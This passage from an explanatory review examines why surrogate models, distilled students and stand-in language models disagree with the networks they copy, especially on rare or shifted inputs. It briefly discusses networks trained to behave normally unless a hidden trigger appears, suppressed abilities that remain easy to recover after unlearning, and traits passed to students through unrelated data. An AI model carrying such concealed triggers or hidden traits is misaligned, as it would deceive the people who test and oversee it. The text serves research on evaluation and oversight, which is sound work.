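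The pruning experiment in *Frequency Matters* is a more direct test because it measured fidelity. Fidelity improved on rare words but fell on common ones, as expected with a fixed budget, although simple frequency weighting does not fully explain the result.

### Students with enough capacity

A surrogate's limited size can't explain every disagreement. In distillation, a student network can have the same architecture as its teacher. Such a student could match the teacher exactly, because it could have the same weights.

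Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on only 200 images, then trained identical students on its outputs for a much larger set, with up to about 700,000 additional images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the students agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

The result was very different for ResNet-56, a deeper network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Agreement between the teacher and an identical student stayed below 80% on test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic photographs to the student's training set. For a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, agreement was 86.5%.

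Stanton and colleagues then tested possible explanations using a teacher that averaged several networks:

- **Capacity:** making the student deeper raised agreement by 2 or 3 percentage points at most.
- **Variety of data:** the best way of altering the training images, which blended pairs of them, gave 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Simple crops and flips gave 84.5%.
- **Reused data:** training the student on images that the teacher had not seen improved agreement slightly, but even the best result was only about 85%.

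The students often failed to match the teacher even on their own training images. When both were ResNet-20s, a smaller network, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of these images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers also tried starting the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the student still disagreed with the teacher substantially. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement.

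So a matching student existed, but ordinary training found it only when it started nearby. Starting from the teacher's initial random weights did not help. The student agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% from a fresh random start.

These percentages are averages, so they don't show whether the disagreements fell on unusual photographs. Rare classes can't explain the disagreements, since all 100 classes in the photograph collection are equally common. Imperfect training is therefore a separate source of disagreement that could exist even if every kind of input were equally common.

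Imperfect training may also concentrate disagreement on rare inputs. Each training step follows the slope of the average loss, so a group that makes up 0.1% of the inputs has a hundredth of the influence of an equally badly fitted group that makes up 10%. If the student learned each group separately, at a speed proportional to its share, the rare group would take 100 times as long to reach the same error. Even a student with ample capacity could therefore do worst on rare groups when training ends. But real networks use the same weights for many groups, so learning a common one can speed up or undo progress on a rare one.

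Limited data can also cause a student to miss rare rules. Training minimises the student's disagreement with the teacher on a sample of inputs, which may contain no examples of a rare rule. A rule that governs one input in 50,000 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a random sample of 50,000. If it never appears, it has zero weight in the objective, and the student matches the teacher on those inputs only if something it learned from other inputs happens to carry over.

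In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) measured how well students match their teachers when given more data. They trained teachers on 60,000 images from a synthetic collection of about 6 million, and students on up to 20 times as many. The gap between student-teacher agreement on training images and on test images shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would roughly halve it.

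But the two figures converged on a level below 100%, even when the student had about 77 times as many parameters as its teacher. A shortage of data explains the disagreement that disappears as the sample grows. The rest must have another cause, such as imperfect training or differences between the two designs. Lanzillotta and colleagues caution that they hadn't tuned the training settings for these networks, so better training might have raised that level.

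More varied data can also make the student harder to train. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of the altered training images. Yet it agreed with the teacher more often on test images than students trained with some other treatments, even though those students had matched the teacher more closely in training. Adding unusual inputs to the training set can therefore improve agreement on test data even when the student still disagrees with the teacher on many of the added inputs.

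Distilled language models can also become more accurate without matching their teachers more closely. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest student's average mathematics score by 10.4%, but across the students, mathematics scores had no statistically significant correlation with how often a student's answers matched its teacher's. The researchers used larger teachers and trained only a small set of added weights, so this experiment can't separate the effect of limited size from that of imperfect training.

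## Why can ordinary inputs leave a surrogate's behaviour elsewhere undetermined?

Fitting a surrogate to minimise its average error over the input distribution D gives little weight to rare inputs and none to inputs that D never produces. Two surrogates can therefore both match the network perfectly on D and still disagree with each other everywhere else.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simple example. On D, two input features rise and fall together and always have the same sign. The network's answer depends only on the sign of the second feature, and the surrogate's only on the sign of the first, so fidelity on D is 100%. If the features become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

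The same thing could happen with road signs. Suppose that in D every stop sign is red and octagonal, and no other sign is red or octagonal. A network that identifies stop signs by colour and a surrogate that identifies them by shape will agree on every photograph in D, but they will disagree on a stop sign that has faded to grey.

### Beyond the range of the data

A model's output where there are no data depends on what kind of model it is. For example, a network might output its single input x unchanged, where x always lies between 0 and 1 in D. A decision tree splits that range into intervals and gives one answer for each. If it uses ten equal intervals and outputs the midpoint of each, it is never off by more than 0.05 in that range, and its R² is 0.99.

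Every x above 1 falls into the tree's last interval, so the tree still outputs 0.95 while the network's output keeps rising. The gap is 1.05 at x = 2 and 9.05 at x = 10. Using 100 intervals raises the R² on D to 0.9999, but the gap at x = 10 is still about 9.

Label agreement can hide the problem completely. If both models raise an alarm when their output exceeds 1.5, neither does so on D, so fidelity there is 100%, even though they always disagree above 1.5.

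The outputs of trained networks often do continue in straight lines beyond the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that, along lines leading away from the origin, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its output must become straight eventually, but they found that it does so almost as soon as the data end.

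They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the slope in any direction settles to a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance. The proof assumes an extremely wide network trained in tiny steps. In their experiments, the pattern also held across various depths, widths and learning rates.

The gap between such a network and a tree therefore grows with distance, unless the network's slope in that direction is zero, like the tree's. A linear surrogate can also be wrong outside D if the network's slope changes there. For example, if the network outputs the absolute value of x and D contains only positive values, the best linear surrogate outputs x. It matches the network exactly on D, but at x = −3 it outputs −3 while the network outputs 3.

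Knowing the task also doesn't determine what the network does outside its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can learn a linear rule correctly for all inputs if it has enough training data and the data surround the origin in every direction. When they held one feature constant in training, or kept some features on one side of zero, the errors outside the training data were much larger. So a surrogate that follows the true rule could still disagree with the network on those inputs.

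The gap doesn't always grow without limit. Some networks use tanh units, whose outputs level off, so a tree's constant answer may stay fairly close. Many inputs, such as pixels with a maximum brightness of 255, have a fixed range, which also limits the gap.

A surrogate is more likely to match the network outside the data if it uses the same operations. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that learn graph algorithms. To find shortest paths, an algorithm repeatedly adds distances and takes the smallest. If the designers build the "take the smallest" step into the network, it only has to learn addition, which is linear, and can then handle larger graphs than it was trained on. To build the right operations into a surrogate, its maker would have to know which ones the network uses, and the network's outputs on D may not show this.

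### Parts that ordinary inputs never switch on

Some parts of a network may have no effect on ordinary inputs, in which case the outputs on those inputs contain no information about them. Jagielski and colleagues built an extreme example by hand. It starts with three ReLUs that respond to a single input coordinate x:

Bump(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 × ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

This is zero up to a, rises to a peak halfway between a and b, falls back to zero at b and stays there. Multiplying it by 2/(b − a) makes the peak equal to 1. (The published proof leaves out the 2, which would make the finished network output zero everywhere.) The network computes one bump for each of three coordinates and combines them:

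Output = ReLU(bump₁ + bump₂ + bump₃ − 2)

No bump exceeds 1, so the output can be positive only if all three bumps are above zero. The network therefore outputs zero everywhere outside a small box (a "rectangle" in the paper).

Suppose each coordinate has 256 possible values, like the brightness of a pixel, and the box contains just one value of each coordinate. Then only one input in 256³ (about 16.8 million) gives a non-zero output. A surrogate that always outputs zero agrees with the network on 99.999994% of uniformly random inputs, and a test on a million such inputs has about a 6% chance of finding a disagreement.

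These figures apply only to uniformly random inputs. If the box corresponds to three black pixels in the corners of a photo, night-time photos might often fall into it.

The example also shows a limit on what querying a network can reveal. There are about 16.8 million possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. In the worst case, finding the right box takes nearly 16.8 million queries. With ten coordinates instead of three, the number rises to about 10²⁴, although the network needs only 30 ReLUs for its bumps.

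Someone who can see the weights can work out the box directly from them. But comparing two networks is still NP-hard, and the proof uses the same bump. Suppose a network has one on-off input for each of the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14. It adds up the numbers that are switched on and applies a bump so narrow that only a total of exactly 19 gives a non-zero output. Switching on 5 and 14 gives that total. If the target is 20 instead, no combination reaches it, so the network always outputs zero.

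Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero therefore means deciding whether any subset of the numbers adds up to the target. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so deciding whether any two networks are equivalent is at least as hard.

Jagielski and colleagues call these cases "pathologies". Their existence rules out a general guarantee, but they aren't typical of neural networks, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce isolated boxes. Trained networks may contain milder versions, such as the components outside the name-prediction circuit that seem to become active in romantic contexts. People can also deliberately train a network to behave normally unless its input contains a hidden trigger, and ordinary test inputs would be unlikely to reveal that trigger.

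### Abilities that the outputs don't show

Two trained networks can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they could easily learn to do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They trained two student models to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the English-only model fell close to zero.

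The researchers then trained both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at similar rates. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

Even a fidelity test on Korean text would have missed the difference, because both students had also learned to match the English-only model on Korean. The ability appears only after more training has changed the weights, so it isn't strictly a disagreement between surrogate and network. But it still matters to someone who studies a surrogate to judge what another person could get the network to do.

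Lee and colleagues then tried this with realistic teachers. They suppressed an ability in a trained model with three standard "unlearning" methods and trained a student from random weights to copy the result. The student usually kept the wanted abilities, but it relearned the suppressed one much more slowly than its teacher did. In arithmetic, the benefit was smaller for one method. That method's suppressed teacher was worse at addition and still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

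This is useful to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability. But it is a problem for someone who uses the student as a surrogate, because the student's behaviour would suggest that the ability is gone when it is still easy to recover in the network.

### Traits that the training data don't show

Students can also acquire traits that nobody can see in their training data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. The student, which started as the same model without the instruction, became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

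van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But the same model became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

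The usual explanation depends on the shared starting point. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much each output on the student's training inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η × JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

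Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any inputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, unless the outputs on those inputs don't depend on the change. The new weights also affect the student's behaviour on other inputs. If the two models start with different weights, the argument no longer guarantees this.

In one experiment, a small image network, the teacher, learns to classify handwritten digits but also has a few extra outputs that nobody trains. A student network learns to copy only these extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three extra outputs were enough for a student to classify more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

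*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the layers that both sets of outputs share. Its cleanest result assumes that teacher and student each take a single training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined longer training and found that the student's updates stayed weakly aligned with the digit task throughout, and that this alignment helped cause the transfer.

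Some researchers concluded that a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, argues that only networks with the same starting weights would develop similar enough internal structures. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer without one, though it is much weaker. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for it than every control student:

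| What the two Pythia models shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

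Part of the signal may be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5–36% remained in OLMo models.

Whether a test detects the trait can depend on details that seem irrelevant. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's default instructions at the start of every example. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them. A tester who left out the instructions would therefore have seen a rise of only 4 percentage points from the 8.9% rate before training.

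Nief and colleagues found transfer when they trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA.

What the student copies also matters. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a numerical task, and a student trained on unrelated text copied either the teacher's probabilities for each next token or just the tokens the teacher produced. The student's average R² on the task was 0.38 when it copied the probabilities and zero when it copied only the tokens, compared with 0.92 for the teacher.

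These experiments are compatible with those on unlearning. Students that start from random weights tend to learn only the behaviour they copy, while students that start with weights close to the teacher's can pick up or keep much more, so the training examples alone don't determine the result. A decision tree or a short program shares no starting weights with the network, so it is more like a student that starts from random weights. If it lacks some trait or suppressed ability, that is little evidence that the network lacks it too.

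### When the surrogate chooses the actions

A surrogate that controls a car or plays a game affects which inputs come next. One mistake can take it into a situation that the network never encountered and that the surrogate was not fitted to handle. It may then make another mistake and move even further from the situations it was fitted on.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get, using an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the surrogate's disagreement rate in the situations that the network itself gets into. Suppose that a run has T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then:

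Surrogate's total cost ≤ network's total cost + T² × ε

The bound grows with the square of T because an early mistake can lead to many later ones. The chance that the surrogate has made a mistake by step t is at most about t × ε. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every step after its first one, so adding these chances over all T steps gives about T² × ε / 2 mistakes, which is within the bound.

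For example, suppose that a surrogate has 99.9% fidelity in the situations the network encounters and makes 100 decisions per run. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would make one mistake every ten runs on average. If the first mistake makes every later decision in the run wrong too, it makes about 4.9 mistakes per run on average. Its disagreement rate in the situations its own decisions lead to is then 4.9%, or 49 times the rate in the network's situations.

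Some tasks show this quadratic growth, but in many others errors grow more slowly. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can return if the surrogate steers correctly from there. Errors also don't compound if the network stays in control and the surrogate only predicts its next action. But they can compound when someone simulates the surrogate to predict a whole run, because the simulation can drift away from what the network would have done.

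Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the network, record the situations it encounters and its actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the network what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new surrogate and return to step 2.

If the surrogate goes off course, the next round of data includes the actions the network would take to get back. At the end, the maker keeps the surrogate that performs best in validation.

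Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one surrogate has a disagreement rate, in the situations its own actions lead to, close to the best that any single surrogate could achieve on all the collected data. If the network can recover from a single wrong action with little loss of performance, the surrogate's performance shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round and a well-behaved loss function, so it does not directly cover every decision tree.

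Bastani and colleagues used VIPER, a version of DAgger, to build the decision trees that they verified. They found that DAgger, which treats all mistakes alike, produced much larger trees than necessary. VIPER also uses the network's estimates of each action's future reward to give priority to situations where the choice of action matters most. In a game like Pong, this would mean concentrating on moments when a wrong move loses the ball.

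The trees VIPER extracted received perfect reward in the reported tasks, but they may still disagree with the network, because VIPER can leave disagreements uncorrected when they reduce reward only slightly.

Querying the network on more inputs can't help a surrogate that lacks the capacity to fit the additional outputs. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees extracted with VIPER perform poorly if a tree is a poor approximation of the network.

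### Fitting to a wider range of inputs

A surrogate that doesn't act can also benefit from data beyond D, but its maker has to decide which inputs to add. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called ROPE, which changes a few features of each training example by small amounts and fits the surrogate to the worst result. In place of the average loss on D, it minimises:

Average over x in D of [ the largest loss at x + δ, over all allowed changes δ ]

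This helps with the two features that always moved together. If ROPE changes the second feature alone, the network's answer can change while the surrogate's stays the same, which gives the fitting procedure evidence that the second feature matters. The paper proves a general version for numerical outputs. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then an allowed change to a single feature shifts the network's output and the surrogate's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

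The tests of ROPE used networks that predict whether defendants will reoffend on bail, whether students will graduate on time and whether patients have diabetes. Each surrogate was built with data from one US state, school district or county, and its fidelity was measured on data from another. The tests compared ROPE with three established methods, which were LIME and SHAP, which combine simple linear models of individual predictions, and MUSE, which produces sets of rules.

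| Surrogate | Bail: original → shifted | School: original → shifted | Health: original → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The broader fitting made the gap much smaller but in most cases did not remove it. On the health data, disagreement rose under shift from 16% to 22% for ROPE's rule sets and from 21% to 39% for MUSE. ROPE's rule sets also had the highest fidelity on the original data, so the improvement under shift didn't reduce their fidelity there.

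The single linear model on the school data was the only surrogate with no gap, and it agreed with the network just 57% of the time in both districts. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists the change in fidelity between original and altered inputs as a measure of a surrogate's robustness. The linear model would get a perfect score on this measure for the move between districts, even though it was a poor surrogate in both.

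The original figures come from the data used to fit the surrogates. Some of the drop may therefore be due to ordinary overfitting, which would also appear on new data from the same place. Testing on a held-out sample from the original state, district or county would have separated overfitting from the effect of the shift.

ROPE also protects only against the kinds of change its user allows, but two states can differ in many features at once, and by more than a small amount. For rule sets, the method tries a random sample of changes instead of searching exactly for the worst one, and that sample would almost certainly miss something like the one-in-16.8-million box. A search that uses the network's internal states, like the one that found counterexamples for automata, can sometimes reach inputs that random changes miss.

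## Would any two models disagree on these inputs?

Many unusual inputs lie close to a boundary between two answers, or have no clear answer, so almost any change to the network could change its output there. This, rather than simplification, may be why disagreements gather on such inputs. If so, two copies of the same network trained with different random choices would disagree on the same inputs, and replacing the network with a decision tree would add little disagreement. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers fit this explanation, since full-size copies disagreed with the original about five times as often on adversarial images as on ordinary ones.

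### Subtracting retraining disagreement

To test the explanation, someone can train several copies of the network and measure how often they disagree with one another in each group of inputs. Subtracting this retraining disagreement from the surrogate's disagreement with the network leaves an excess:

Excess in group i = surrogate disagreement in group i − retraining disagreement in group i

In the road-sign example, the surrogate and the network disagreed on 2,000 of 100,000 photographs, including 200 of the 1,000 that show snow. Suppose that two copies of the network disagree on 980 photographs, including 180 of the snowy ones:

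| | Snow | All photographs | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and network | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Two copies of the network | 18% | 0.98% | 18.4 |
| Excess | 2% | 1.02% | 2.0 |

The ratio falls from 10 to about 2 because a retrained copy would disagree with the network on snowy photographs almost as often as the surrogate does. Subtracting the copies' disagreement rate can also raise the ratio. If the copies disagree on only 20 snowy photographs and 980 others, the excess is 18% in snow and 1% overall, so the ratio is 18.

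The control needs many examples from each group. If the two rates in snow came from separate samples of 1,000 photographs, the sampling error of the 2-point excess would be about 1.8 points, so the excess might not be real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, a small language model. The paper estimates that this figure would have been only 0.21 points with an unlimited test set.

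The surrogate and a retrained copy may differ from the network on different photographs, so the excess is not a count of the disagreements that simplification causes. It can even be negative, because a surrogate is made from one particular network and can reproduce quirks that a retrained copy lacks.

A high retraining disagreement doesn't make the surrogate more reliable. Someone who uses it to predict this network's answers in snow will still be wrong 20% of the time. The control helps explain the disagreement and shows whether a better surrogate should focus on snow or on all inputs.

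*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues for the same control when researchers compare training methods. In its experiments, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually report. Comparing the most common labels of many networks, as Hooker and colleagues did, removes much of this variation but doesn't measure it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

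*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may behave differently on other inputs, and a choice as arbitrary as the random seed then determines which behaviour the user gets. The researchers trained models that differed only in such choices and stress-tested them with inputs designed to check particular behaviours. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

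Some errors are structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Other copies trained on the same photographs would probably learn to use the ink too and make the same mistakes on unmarked skin. Retrained copies of a network can therefore agree on inputs that the network often gets wrong. If a surrogate often disagreed with the network on those inputs, the ambiguity of the inputs could not be the reason.

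McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found both patterns in one set of models. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies shared pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

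The researchers then tested the copies on examples designed to catch models that rely on shared words and ignore sentence structure. Some of these examples swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on the swapped examples ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies and averaged 19%. Since there were only two possible labels, the best and worst copies disagreed on about 66% of these examples.

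The average pair of copies disagreed less. If a share q of the copies gets an example right, two randomly chosen copies disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). With an average q of 0.19, the average disagreement can't exceed about 31%. On ordinary examples, which had three possible labels, the average disagreement was 6.9%.

Passive sentences gave the opposite result. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but the copies were right on only about 1% of such examples. By the same formula, two copies disagreed on at most about 2% of them, less than on ordinary examples. The copies performed fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of these special examples.

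So unusual inputs don't always produce high retraining disagreement, and when they do, the cause isn't always ambiguity, since people find the doctor and lawyer example easy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence that McCoy and colleagues' copies fall into two groups. One group uses grammar, while the other treats a sentence much like an unordered list of words. The two groups' weights lie in separate regions of low training loss, which suggests that the groups learned different rules rather than slightly different versions of the same rule.

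This matters for surrogates because each copy can follow a definite rule even when the rule varies between copies. A surrogate built from a copy that uses grammar could reproduce that rule, even though retrained copies often disagree on the same examples.

### Rare words in retrained language models

Training a large language model several times is expensive, so researchers long had few models to compare in this way. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models in *PolyPythias*, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

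Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five copies of a language model at each size, each trained from a different random seed, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They measured the KL divergence between the copies' predictions for 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. The predictions grew more alike at first, while the copies were learning how common each token is. They then diverged as the copies began to use context, even though all of them were improving at predicting the text. The larger models' predictions later became more alike again, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

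By the end of training, the copies' predictions were close when the next token was frequent, but further apart than before training when it was rare. Untrained copies start out close together because they give every token nearly the same probability, which makes the increase for rare tokens less striking. But the gap between frequent and rare tokens shows that retraining alone can concentrate disagreement on rare tokens.

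Difficulty doesn't fully account for this gap. The copies agreed closely on tokens that were almost certain, but they diverged about as much on tokens with a probability of about 50% as on those below 1%. However, Fehlauer and colleagues grouped predictions by the token that actually came next, which the models could not see. Rare words may tend to follow contexts that allow many continuations, and the copies may disagree because of the context.

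Wang and Bagci found that compressed models lose rare facts first. Compression may be especially damaging to rare facts, or rare facts may be fragile under any change to the model. Retraining the same models and testing them on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

The size of the baseline also depends on which copies go into it. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the 410-million-parameter Pythia copies, those with seeds 3 and 4, were much further from the other copies than those copies were from one another. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds include seed 3, so four of the ten pairs at that size include an outlier. Subtracting this inflated baseline would make a surrogate look better than it is.

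Repeating only the last stage of training could underestimate retraining disagreement. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have varied more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a small model's pretraining run affects which jailbreaks work on it much more than the random choices in its later safety training do. Varying only the order of the data is not enough either, because *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models that saw the same data in the same order but started from different weights.

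### Agreement on the line

For many shifts, the disagreement between two networks follows a regular pattern. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets, mostly of images. They measured how often each pair agreed on ordinary test data and on the shifted data. For many of the shifts, the results fell close to a straight line:

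Φ⁻¹(agreement under shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary agreement) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. On six of the eight shifts in the main results, the line had an R² of at least 0.97, even though many pairs combined networks of different designs. It also had almost the same slope and intercept as the line relating the networks' accuracy on the two datasets. Researchers can therefore use agreement to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

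For small photographs with simulated snow, a was 0.766 and b was −0.266. These values imply the following:

| Ordinary agreement | Agreement in snow | Disagreement in snow ÷ ordinary disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 76% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 84% | 3.2 |
| 98% | 90% | 4.8 |

Pairs of networks that disagree less on ordinary images also disagree less on snowy ones, but their disagreement grows by a larger factor. Suppose a surrogate with 98% fidelity disagreed with its network five times as often on snowy images as on ordinary ones. The line predicts about the same increase for two networks that agree on 98% of ordinary images, so the high ratio alone would not show that simplification had made the disagreement worse.

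The pattern fails for some shifts. The R² was only 0.23 on images of cancer tissue and 0.42 on photographs from wildlife cameras. In these cases, accuracy on ordinary data was also weakly related to accuracy on shifted data.

If surrogates such as trees or programs fell on the same line as networks, their fidelity under shift would depend on their ordinary fidelity and not on their form. Raising ordinary fidelity would then improve fidelity under shift by a predictable amount. But anyone with inputs from the new distribution can already run both models on them and count the disagreements, so the line would be more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. A surrogate below the line would lose more fidelity under shift than another network with the same ordinary fidelity.

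Baek and colleagues also tested other kinds of model, including random forests (collections of decision trees), SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They paired each model only with others of its own family, so never with a network. For several families, agreement still followed a line on some shifts, but not the same line as accuracy. There is no known test of pairs from different families.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' bail data provide rough but discouraging evidence. Two surrogates began with similar fidelity, but in the new state one fell from 79% to 64% and the other from 82% to 77%, so no single line relating fidelity before and after the shift fits them well. However, the data cover only a few surrogates, and some were designed specifically to resist shifts.

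### Stand-ins that were trained separately

People also use one language model as a stand-in for another that is too large or too closed to study directly. Because the two models are trained separately, they disagree partly for the same reasons that two training runs of one model would. Differences in size, design or training data add to this disagreement.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether small models can be used to predict how a change in training data would affect a large one. They trained models of several sizes on ten different collections of text and measured their loss on six test sets. On most test sets, the collections that led to lower loss in a 57-million-parameter model also did so in a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. On some multiple-choice tests, the small models' losses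 tracked the large model's even when the small models answered no better than chance.

A model at chance can't be a faithful copy of an accurate one. If one model gets 25% of questions right and another gets 60%, they must disagree on at least 35%. A stand-in can still predict how an average will change while failing to predict individual answers. The tracking was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and on many individual SQuAD questions.

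Chlenski and colleagues compared models' answers on individual inputs and the reasons for those answers. They removed one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded how much each removal changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Across pairs of eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the preferences but only 0.45 for the changes. Repeating the measurements gave a squared correlation of at least 0.91, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

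Part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. The gap was much smaller when the researchers separated those questions, but the models still often responded differently to the same removal.

If an extracted surrogate gives the same answers as the network but responds to different parts of the input, the two can disagree when those parts change. Testing fidelity on edited inputs could reveal the problem before the input distribution actually shifts.

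The match also varied from prompt to prompt. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, stood in for the closed model GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

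The percentages themselves don't apply to surrogates built from the network, which can use its outputs or weights and so have a better chance of reproducing its particular choices. An outsider also can't work out how much of the mismatch with GPT-4o is retraining disagreement, because that would require training GPT-4o again.

### Surrogates that are right when the network is wrong

Some disagreements occur because the surrogate is the better model. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a simulation of the universe to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a halo, a clump of dark matter, from the properties of nearby halos. They then used symbolic regression to search for short formulas that fit the network's internal steps, and combined these formulas into one equation.

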